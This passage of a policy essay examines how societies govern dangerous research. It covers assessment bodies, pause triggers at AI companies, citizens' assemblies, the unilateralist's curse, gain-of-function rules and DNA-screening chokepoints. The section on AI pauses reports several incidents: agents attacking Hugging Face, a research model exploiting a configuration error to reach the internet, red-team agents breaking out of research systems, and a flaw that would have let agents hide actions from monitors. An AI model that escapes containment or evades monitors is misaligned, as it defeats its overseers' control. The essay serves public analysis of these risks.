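The Office of Technology Assessment had a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, which helped make its work credible to both sides. Its 1983 study of lie detectors informed a law that stopped most private employers from using them. But a full study could take two years, and critics complained that reports arrived after Congress had voted. Some Republicans also resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plans. After Republicans won control of Congress, they cut the office's funding, and it closed in 1995. Closing it saved only about $20 million a year.

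The 2022 Act covers a wider range of dangers, from asteroids and nuclear war to the accidental or deliberate misuse of new technologies. It makes the homeland security secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency responsible for assessing these dangers and requires them to follow the assessment with a strategy and an exercise. This connects assessment to action better than the old office did. The Act's weakness is that, after the first report, it requires a new one only every ten years. That may be enough for asteroids, but AI or biotechnology could change radically between reports.

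The British and American AI institutes work much faster because they test the models themselves. In 2024 they jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take control of it, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. A company will usually fix a fault that is embarrassing and easy to fix, but neither institute could make a company delay a profitable product. Governments can also easily change the institutes' purpose, as both did in 2025 when they removed "safety" from the institutes' names and shifted the emphasis towards national security.

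Older institutions can speed up too. In June 2026 the US National Academies, known for long and careful studies, published a "rapid expert consultation" on AI and computer security. Its advice, summarised in Galvin (2026), *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, includes better software, faster responses to threats and more sharing of intelligence.

Separating assessors from decision-makers can help, because a body that must defend its own past decisions has a reason to play down bad news, as the FAA arguably did with the 737 MAX. But decision-makers must be required to answer the assessors. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. A similar duty to answer the AI institutes would cost almost nothing and would show whether the assessment or the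 decision caused a delay.

### What makes a trigger credible

A government or company can save more time by making part of the decision before the danger appears. One way is to agree on a trigger, a condition that requires a stated action once it is met. People can argue about the condition calmly, before money and reputations depend on the answer.

American nuclear reactors have long worked under such rules. Each licence lists the safety equipment that must be working. If one of the emergency diesel generators fails, for example, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it. If it is still broken then, the operator must begin shutting the reactor down, even if managers believe the plant is safe. Federal inspectors based at the site can see whether the operator complies.

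The rule is credible because it has four parts: a measurable condition, a named decider, a required act and an outside check. If the condition is vague, people will dispute whether it has been met. Without a named decider, each official can wait for another to act. A rule that requires only "appropriate measures" leaves officials to decide later what to do. The outside check matters most when the decider would lose money by acting.

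The EU AI Act has a trigger with all four parts. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can designate a model even if the developer doesn't report it, and the scientific panel can alert the Commission. The condition is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, because a small model trained on the right data may be more dangerous than a large one.

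A condition closer to the danger is usually harder to measure, so false alarms become a problem. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so about five alarms in six will be false. If each alarm led to a permanent ban, companies would soon persuade politicians to scrap the test. It makes more sense for an alarm to lead to a short pause and a better test, with stronger measures only if the second test also flags the model.

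### How the AI companies' triggers have worked

AI companies wrote triggers for themselves before governments did. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It applied the policy in May 2025, when it added protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But Anthropic both wrote the policy and decided how to apply it, and about a week earlier it had relaxed the security standard for such models so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

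In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, the others may catch up and the world may be no safer. But the change means the trigger no longer binds the company when stopping would be expensive. Outsiders can also hardly check whether a company has a "significant lead", since its rivals keep their best models secret.

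OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that some training had stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for computer attacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

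OpenAI had therefore written down a condition and what it had to do when that condition was met. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework while its models were approaching the limits. The condition for restarting was also loose. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted to test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its *Path to Astra*.

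The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that both pauses came within three months. This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by finding unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to its statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

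The pause was useful because OpenAI found and fixed real security flaws, but the outside check was weak. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not verified this. A stronger trigger would have required them to confirm the fixes before training restarted.

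Between these two events, the heads of the leading companies began to call for a slower pace. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on security. He also introduced a 14-day wait before the company can use a new frontier model to help build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It also reports that METR, an outside evaluator with access since October, found that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

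Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, so Anthropic paused voluntarily, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. The company used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, although UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued. This is some evidence that a company can slow down without a binding rule, but weak evidence that it would do so for long or while behind its competitors. The 14-day wait looks more like a proper trigger, since anyone inside the company can tell when a new model is ready and count the days, but Anthropic can change its length at any time.

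Many critics doubt that companies should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects commercial motives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, and that its racing to set an example also pushes others to build more powerful systems. These criticisms don't prove that the delay was insincere, but a trigger should work regardless of the decider's motives.

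Amodei now agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. According to UA.News, he proposes federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, have government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. He still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. No one could enforce such a limit without a measurable condition, and there is no accepted scale for intelligence beyond the human level.

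### Asking the public

Experts can estimate how likely a laboratory is to leak a virus, but they have no special authority to say how much risk its neighbours should bear for the sake of a vaccine. Governments have tried two ways of putting such questions to ordinary people. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen largely by lot hears evidence over several weekends and makes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a larger random sample answers a survey, discusses the subject in small groups with balanced briefings, then answers the survey again.

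In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier recombinant DNA experiments. It appointed a review board of local people, most with no background in the field, to judge whether the research was safe enough for the city. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed, with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal rules required, and the council made this law the next month. The case is good evidence that lay people can master a technical dispute and reach a moderate conclusion. The process took about seven months, though, which is far too slow for an emergency.

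The best experimental evidence on deliberation comes from Fishkin and his colleagues, who brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on the most polarising proposals, while the views of a control group who stayed at home changed little. This shows that deliberation can change what people think, but not that their new opinions were better. The organisers' choice of briefings and experts may also have influenced the direction of the change.

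Governments do not always act on what citizens' assemblies recommend. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens voted by 64 per cent to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and the next year 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members later gave its response 3.3 out of 10. The Irish government had a clear next step, since changing the constitution requires a referendum. An assembly on dangerous technology would need a similarly clear next step, such as a duty on ministers to answer each recommendation by a fixed date.

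Citizens' assemblies are slow, so they are better suited to setting thresholds for action than to deciding individual cases. They could debate, for instance, how likely an escape must be to justify closing a laboratory. Officials could then apply that threshold within hours.

### Deliberating about secrets

Public debate is difficult when the relevant facts are information hazards, meaning that spreading them could cause harm. Citizens can't openly weigh a method for making a virus more contagious if the discussion would teach someone how to do it. But if only officials see the facts, they can use secrecy to hide their mistakes.

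One solution is for a government to choose a small panel of outsiders, partly by lot, vet them and let them see all the secret evidence. Vetting can take months, so the panel would have to exist before it was needed. Vetting would also exclude some people, perhaps because they have relatives abroad, and so make the panel less representative. A greater danger is that members who hear only from officials come to think like them. Members should be able to call their own experts, including known critics, and to say publicly that they disagree, even if they cannot say why.

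Delayed disclosure makes officials answer for their decisions later. Since 1993, the committee that sets American interest rates has had a policy of publishing full transcripts of its meetings after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent once they knew that the public would eventually read their words. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but debated less freely. Publishing the arguments without the speakers' names might preserve some of the benefit while inhibiting debate less.

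A fixed release date is also unsuitable for some dangerous knowledge. An interest-rate discussion is harmless after five years, but a method for making a pathogen may be easier to use by then. It would be safer to make release depend on a condition, such as the existence of a vaccine, and to have a panel review the secrecy every few years. Officials would have to justify each extension.

In his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a government may keep a policy secret only if the public has openly debated whether that kind of secret is justified. Applied to dangerous technologies, this would mean that citizens debate the principles in public and a vetted panel decides the cases in private. For example, an assembly could decide how large a benefit must be to justify a one in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, and whether people in other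 countries count equally, without hearing the name of any pathogen.

A determined official can make almost any decision fit a broad principle, so the weak point is how principles are applied to cases. A government could test for this by giving the same 100 cases to two vetted panels that do not communicate. If the panels disagreed about 30 of them, the principles would be too vague to constrain officials, and the assembly would have to make them more precise. The government could publish the number of disagreements without revealing any of the cases.

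## Deciding whether dangerous research is done and published

A vetted panel can decide only the cases that reach it. Most decisions to do or publish an experiment rest with individual scientists, funders and journals, and any one of them can go ahead after the others have held back, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. This is why Szilard can't keep "easy nukes" secret in Bostrom's thought experiment.

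### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing would be too dangerous. The most optimistic member disagrees, because the discovery might help people develop defences, and he makes the decision for everyone by mentioning it at a conference.

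In their model, several people can each take a step that would affect everybody. Nobody knows the step's true value, so each person estimates it, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, a person takes it only when her error is large enough to make the estimate positive. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of making such an error, the chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

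Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful step safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With 100 laboratories it is more than 99 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, each of the 20 could make this mistake only about once in 390 cases.

If none of the laboratories is biased, the average of their estimates will probably be close to the truth. But the highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to be further from the truth in larger groups. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much.

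The figure of 64 per cent holds only if the laboratories err independently. If they all relied on the same study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure would fall towards 5 per cent. But shared errors also make consulting the other laboratories less useful.

### Pooling, deferring and voting

The laboratories could address this by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which would replace 20 rough estimates with one better one. But sharing takes time, and laboratories may not know who else is considering the step. If the evidence is an information hazard, sharing it may also be the act in dispute.

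A scientist who can't consult anyone can still allow for the curse by assuming that she is the most optimistic person in her position and asking whether the step would still look worthwhile. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the net benefit is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54 times the typical error, and if four can, above 1 times the typical error. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that sufficiently rational agents can therefore avoid the curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideal reasoners could, but doubt that people can do the calculation in practice.

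They also suggest that people keep their own opinions but let a group decide what they do. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person would help. If the head of the laboratory in the tallest building decided for all 20, the chance of a wrong decision to proceed would fall back to 5 per cent. A majority vote is better still, because 11 laboratories would have to make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be less than one in a billion. No real vote is that reliable, since scientists share training and assumptions. If a common error misled most of them in one case out of 100, the vote would go wrong at least that often.

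Who votes also matters. Laboratories that can do an experiment have often developed that ability because their researchers thought the work worthwhile, so a vote among them favours going ahead. Including everyone an accident could harm would be fairer but much harder to arrange. A national authority can decide for all the laboratories in its country, but the work can still go ahead in the most permissive country and put the rest of the world at risk.

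Scientists have sometimes held off on risky research until they could consult one another. In 1974 American biologists agreed to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers together, and the pause held until their conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

If every participant has a veto, one participant's mistake can block valuable research. Suppose 20 laboratories must all approve a valuable vaccine project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 64 per cent. Majority voting protects against both a single laboratory wrongly blocking valuable research and a single laboratory wrongly going ahead with dangerous research.

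Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm so far. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than failures such as Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. They add that earlier societies suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction, whereas modern science rewards whoever publishes first. Nobody has counted the cases on each side, and even a good average record would not be very reassuring if one failure could do more harm than all the successes did good.

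### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of them from birds. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

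The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish. In December 2011 the board recommended printing the conclusions without the methods, because misuse could do exceptional harm. It had no power to enforce this. The next month flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments. They did not resume until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Participants at a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO), mostly flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay.

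On 30 March 2012 the board changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that the altered viruses were less deadly to the laboratory animals than many people had assumed. Board members also heard that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous natural strains, and that officials had no workable way to send the methods only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

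New evidence made the reversal defensible, but the board got its first chance to act only after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011. Reviewing a finished paper can at best slow the spread of dangerous knowledge that a review of the proposal could have kept from being created.

### Horsepox

The next case fell outside American funding rules. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Tonix, an American company hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for it. Evans told a WHO committee in late 2016, after the work was finished.

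Evans argued that the demonstration would end the debate about whether anyone could rebuild such a virus, and so push governments to prepare. Critics, including the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, thought it might help somebody recreate smallpox. They also saw little benefit, since Canada and the European Union had approved a safer smallpox vaccine in 2013.

*Science* rejected the paper because it judged that the work offered too little new knowledge to justify the burden of a security review. *Nature Communications* also declined it. A committee at *PLOS ONE* then decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because one acceptance was enough for publication despite two refusals. The example is imperfect, since journals also reject papers for reasons unrelated to safety, and *PLOS ONE*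 may have been right.

### Mirror life

Before anyone could create mirror life, scientists began deciding whether anyone should. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally limit bacterial populations recognise molecules by their shape, so both might fail to detect it.

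In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without convincing evidence that they would be safe. The group had 38 members, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. It published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several members had once considered mirror organisms a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. The group thought the capability was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years.

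Their evidence came from experiments on mirror molecules and from general biology, since no mirror organism exists to test. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers have also pointed out that its reversed molecules might make it less able to infect ordinary cells. These doubts are reasons to be less confident in the forecast, but creating the organism to resolve them would mean taking the risk in question.

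Researchers continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that almost everyone agrees. Deciding where research should stop is harder, because some of the work on useful mirror molecules would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. These molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The Straits Times article recommends allowing useful molecules while limiting work aimed at whole organisms, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

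The 38 scientists pooled their judgements early, much as Bostrom and colleagues advise. But their agreement doesn't bind anyone else, and over 30 years many more laboratories may become able to do the work, which makes it more likely that one of them will disagree. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Three days before their paper appeared, the American government had released a policy that withholds federal funding for creating mirror organisms, although it mentions them only in a footnote.

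### American oversight since 2014

That policy is the latest of several American attempts to control gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such experiments are harmless, so policymakers have had to define the dangerous ones each time. The government has applied these rules mainly through its research funding.

In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

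In 2017 a review framework replaced the pause. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services would examine proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens before deciding whether to fund them. It was the only department to set up such a review, and it did not publish its assessments or reveal how many proposals researchers had withdrawn. NIH concluded that neither the pause nor the framework covered a study it had funded on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics disagreed, and Covid-19 made the dispute far more bitter.

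A policy issued in May 2024 combined these reviews with the rules for other research open to misuse. Institutions and funders would review a broad category of work, and federal departments would also review the most dangerous projects. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the policy gave the government no direct control over private research, but directed institutions that took any federal money to oversee privately funded work similarly.

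President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, just as this policy was due to take effect. His order ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China and suspended it elsewhere until new rules were ready. The order allowed 120 days to write them, but the government took more than 14 months. NIH and other funders suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

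The U.S. Government's new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bars federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, and recreating an extinct one. A single independent body reviews any experiment that might produce such an outcome, normally within 90 days, and advises the funder. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start.

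Researchers must first declare whether their own work falls under the rules. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work falls outside the rules, so a random audit would miss, on average, at least three-quarters of the false ones. Funders also check declarations, and a laboratory can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false one. If results are more dangerous than expected, researchers must stop work at once and report the results within 24 hours.

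In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the rules and says they would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) thinks the definitions are so broad that they will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon 2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive in practice. His criticism is persuasive, because honest reviewers could easily disagree about which experiments might do "significant" harm to society.

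A single review body is a good remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but under the policy a project must first pass its institution's own committee and the funding agency. If each of the three independently rejected one good project in ten, 27 per cent of good projects would be rejected. The government could find out whether good projects are being lost this way by sending a sample of rejected proposals to a second panel.

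The larger gap is private research. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is private. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous work would require a new law, and in November the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described this as unfinished. The ban on recreating extinct pathogens would not have stopped the horsepox project, which was funded by a company and done in a Canadian laboratory.

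### Making research pay for its risks

In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed putting a price on the risk of dangerous research. A laboratory or its funder would either buy insurance against the harm the research could do or pay a charge based on a central body's estimate of the risk. The funder would add this expense to the cost of the grant and decide whether the science was worth the total. Laboratories would have a reason to choose safer methods, and scientists would still judge scientific merit.

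Suppose a $1 million grant funds a year of research that has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. If society values each life at $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so the research costs society $11 million in total. A funder that ignores the risk counts only the $1 million grant.

The price is only as accurate as the risk estimate, and experts' estimates have differed enormously. In 2014 Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic from research on highly transmissible flu viruses at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each laboratory-year. Fouchier calculated a chance of less than one in 33 billion for his own work. With the losses assumed above, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure would give a yearly premium of $1 billion, and Fouchier's about $300. A funder could ask insurers to bet their own money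 on an estimate, which would at least discourage careless guesses.

But private insurers could not pay for a $10 trillion loss. A laboratory would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so it has little reason to buy cover for more than it owns. If the law capped its liability at $1 billion, the fair premium in the example would fall from $10 million to $1,000. The United States already limits liability for nuclear accidents, to roughly $16 billion shared across the industry. Insurers also pay only if somebody can trace the harm to its source, and investigators have not done that for Covid-19. It would be even harder to make a laboratory pay if an attacker used its published method years later.

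A charge set by a central body avoids some of these problems, because it can reflect the full expected loss even if nobody could pay compensation. However, a rich funder could buy permission to expose everyone else to a ruinous risk. Pricing is therefore better suited to research whose worst accident a society could survive, with a limit on risk that applies however much a funder pays.

### The case for openness

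Restrictions also do harm that no premium would cover. Scientists correct one another's errors by examining methods, so withholding methods may leave errors uncorrected. In the H5N1 dispute, discussion of the papers corrected exaggerated beliefs about how deadly the viruses were.

Openness can also speed up defences. On 11 January 2020 the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the genome of the new coronavirus without official permission, and within two days American scientists had settled the design of a vaccine. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. Zhang's unilateral decision helped vaccine makers a great deal and gave attackers little, because the virus was already spreading. Publishing a method for making a virus that does not yet exist may help attackers before it helps defenders.

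Supporters of gain-of-function research say that it helps defenders prepare by identifying mutations to watch for and guiding decisions about which vaccines to stockpile. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson replies to one such defence by asking for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research that helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. Other critics argue that safer work, such as developing vaccines against whole families of viruses, could bring similar benefits. Supporters answer that only an experiment can prove that a natural virus could acquire pandemic potential. That may be true, but the proof is worth the risk only if governments would act differently once they had it.

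Secrecy can also protect people who make mistakes. After anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth for more than a decade. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service found that no single body collects reports of all laboratory incidents, which makes it harder to estimate the chance of an escape. Institutions can publish their accidents, their reasons for approving projects and the names of their reviewers without publishing dangerous methods. The 2026 policy requires the review body to name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

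Governments and journals could agree in advance on a list of vetted laboratories that may receive the methods themselves. The list would need to include laboratories in many countries, since the people best placed to use a warning about bird flu may work where the virus is circulating. Each added recipient makes a leak more likely, but a small list could leave out someone who would have found a mistake in the research.

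## Controlling access to materials, tools and knowledge

Someone who has a dangerous method still needs materials and equipment to use it. If only a few suppliers control a necessary item, that item is a chokepoint, and a government can regulate those suppliers instead of watching every potential attacker. Bostrom calls such restrictions a great way to reduce some threats but useless against others. An institution can check in advance which kind of threat it faces.

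### When a chokepoint works

A chokepoint works if attackers need the item and cannot easily make or replace it. There must be few enough suppliers for a government to inspect them all, and the suppliers must be able to tell legitimate customers from dangerous ones without overburdening the legitimate ones. If one of these conditions fails badly, attackers can usually get round the control. In the "easy nukes" scenario, for example, every bomb needs glass, but glass is too widely available to control.

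| Item | Does an attacker need it? | Can an attacker make or replace it? | Suppliers | Telling users apart | Strength as a chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, for a nuclear bomb | Only with plants that so far only states have built | Governments and a few companies | Easy, because there are few users and nearly all have licences | Strong |
| Explosive precursors | Yes, but no single chemical is essential | Often | Thousands of shops and websites | Hard, because farmers, cleaners and hobbyists buy the same chemicals | Weak, but useful for raising alarms |
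| DNA synthesis | For some pathogens, such as extinct ones | Increasingly, with benchtop machines | Many companies in many countries | Feasible, because most customers belong to known institutions | Moderate |
| AI models | Unproven | Yes, if comparable models are public | Few for the best models, but anyone can pass on published weights | Hard, because harmful and harmless questions look alike | Moderate while the developer runs the model, none after it publishes the weights |

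Fissile material is the best chokepoint, even though the knowledge of how to use it is a poor one. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a nuclear bomb, and they had a credible design within about three years. Secrecy about the design would have delayed a capable group only briefly. But the physicists could not have built the bomb, because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium and no way to make any.

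Governments have strengthened this chokepoint by reducing the number of places that have the material. More than 50 countries held weapons-usable material in the early 1990s, and 22 held at least a kilogram in 2023. An American programme that began in 1978 has helped to convert or close more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants that used highly enriched uranium. Once a reactor runs on a safer fuel, its operator has no legitimate need for highly enriched uranium, and there is one fewer site to guard.

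Theft by insiders remains a danger. In 1992 an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, and police caught him by chance. New technology could also weaken control over nuclear material. Bostrom wants to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could lead to smaller plants that use less energy and are easier to build and hide.

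AI models look like a good chokepoint while developers run them on their own computers, because developers can check customers, keep records and cut people off. Developers lose these powers if they publish the weights, which is one reason some release models in stages. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that China's AI industry publishes more of its models, so safeguards inside them are harder to enforce. How much an attacker needs a model is also unclear, because the laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive.

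### A DNA order from request to delivery

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into physical material, and many laboratories have these suppliers do that. Screening is a five-step security check on the order.

A DNA synthesis company first confirms that the customer exists, works for a real organisation and has a plausible use for the product. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern and go into production.

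If there is a match, a specialist reviews the order. Related organisms share many genes, so the matching stretch may be harmless. It may also be dangerous but ordered for a good reason, such as developing a vaccine. The reviewer can ask what the customer plans to do and whether the customer's institution has approved it. The company then fills the order, delays it until the customer gives better answers, or refuses it. If doubts remain, the company reports the order to the authorities. It also keeps records so investigators can trace a sequence later.

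Human review is the expensive part of screening. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that reviewing a flagged order costs €100, which it describes as a cautious figure. A company that flagged one order in 100 would therefore spend an average of €1 per order on reviews.

Refusing an order without reporting it leaves the attacker free to try another company. Suppose 80 per cent of companies screen orders, and each catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen company would get through 28 per cent of the time. If companies refused orders without reporting them, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of success. If every company that caught the order reported it, and the police stopped the attacker before the next attempt, the chance would stay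 at 28 per cent.

The calculation assumes that attackers do not know which companies screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to secure DNA synthesis, include keeping attackers uncertain about this among their goals for 2030. They also want more than 80 per cent of the companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen by then. They warn that recent technical advances may have left many current screening procedures inadequate.

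Estimates of how much of the gene synthesis market already screens orders depend on whether one counts capacity or companies. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a shared screening procedure, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. By the consortium's own estimate, its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only one company that does not screen, however small. The share of companies that screen therefore matters more than their share of capacity. China alone has about 34 per cent of the world's providers, by ChinaTalk's count.

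### What the law requires

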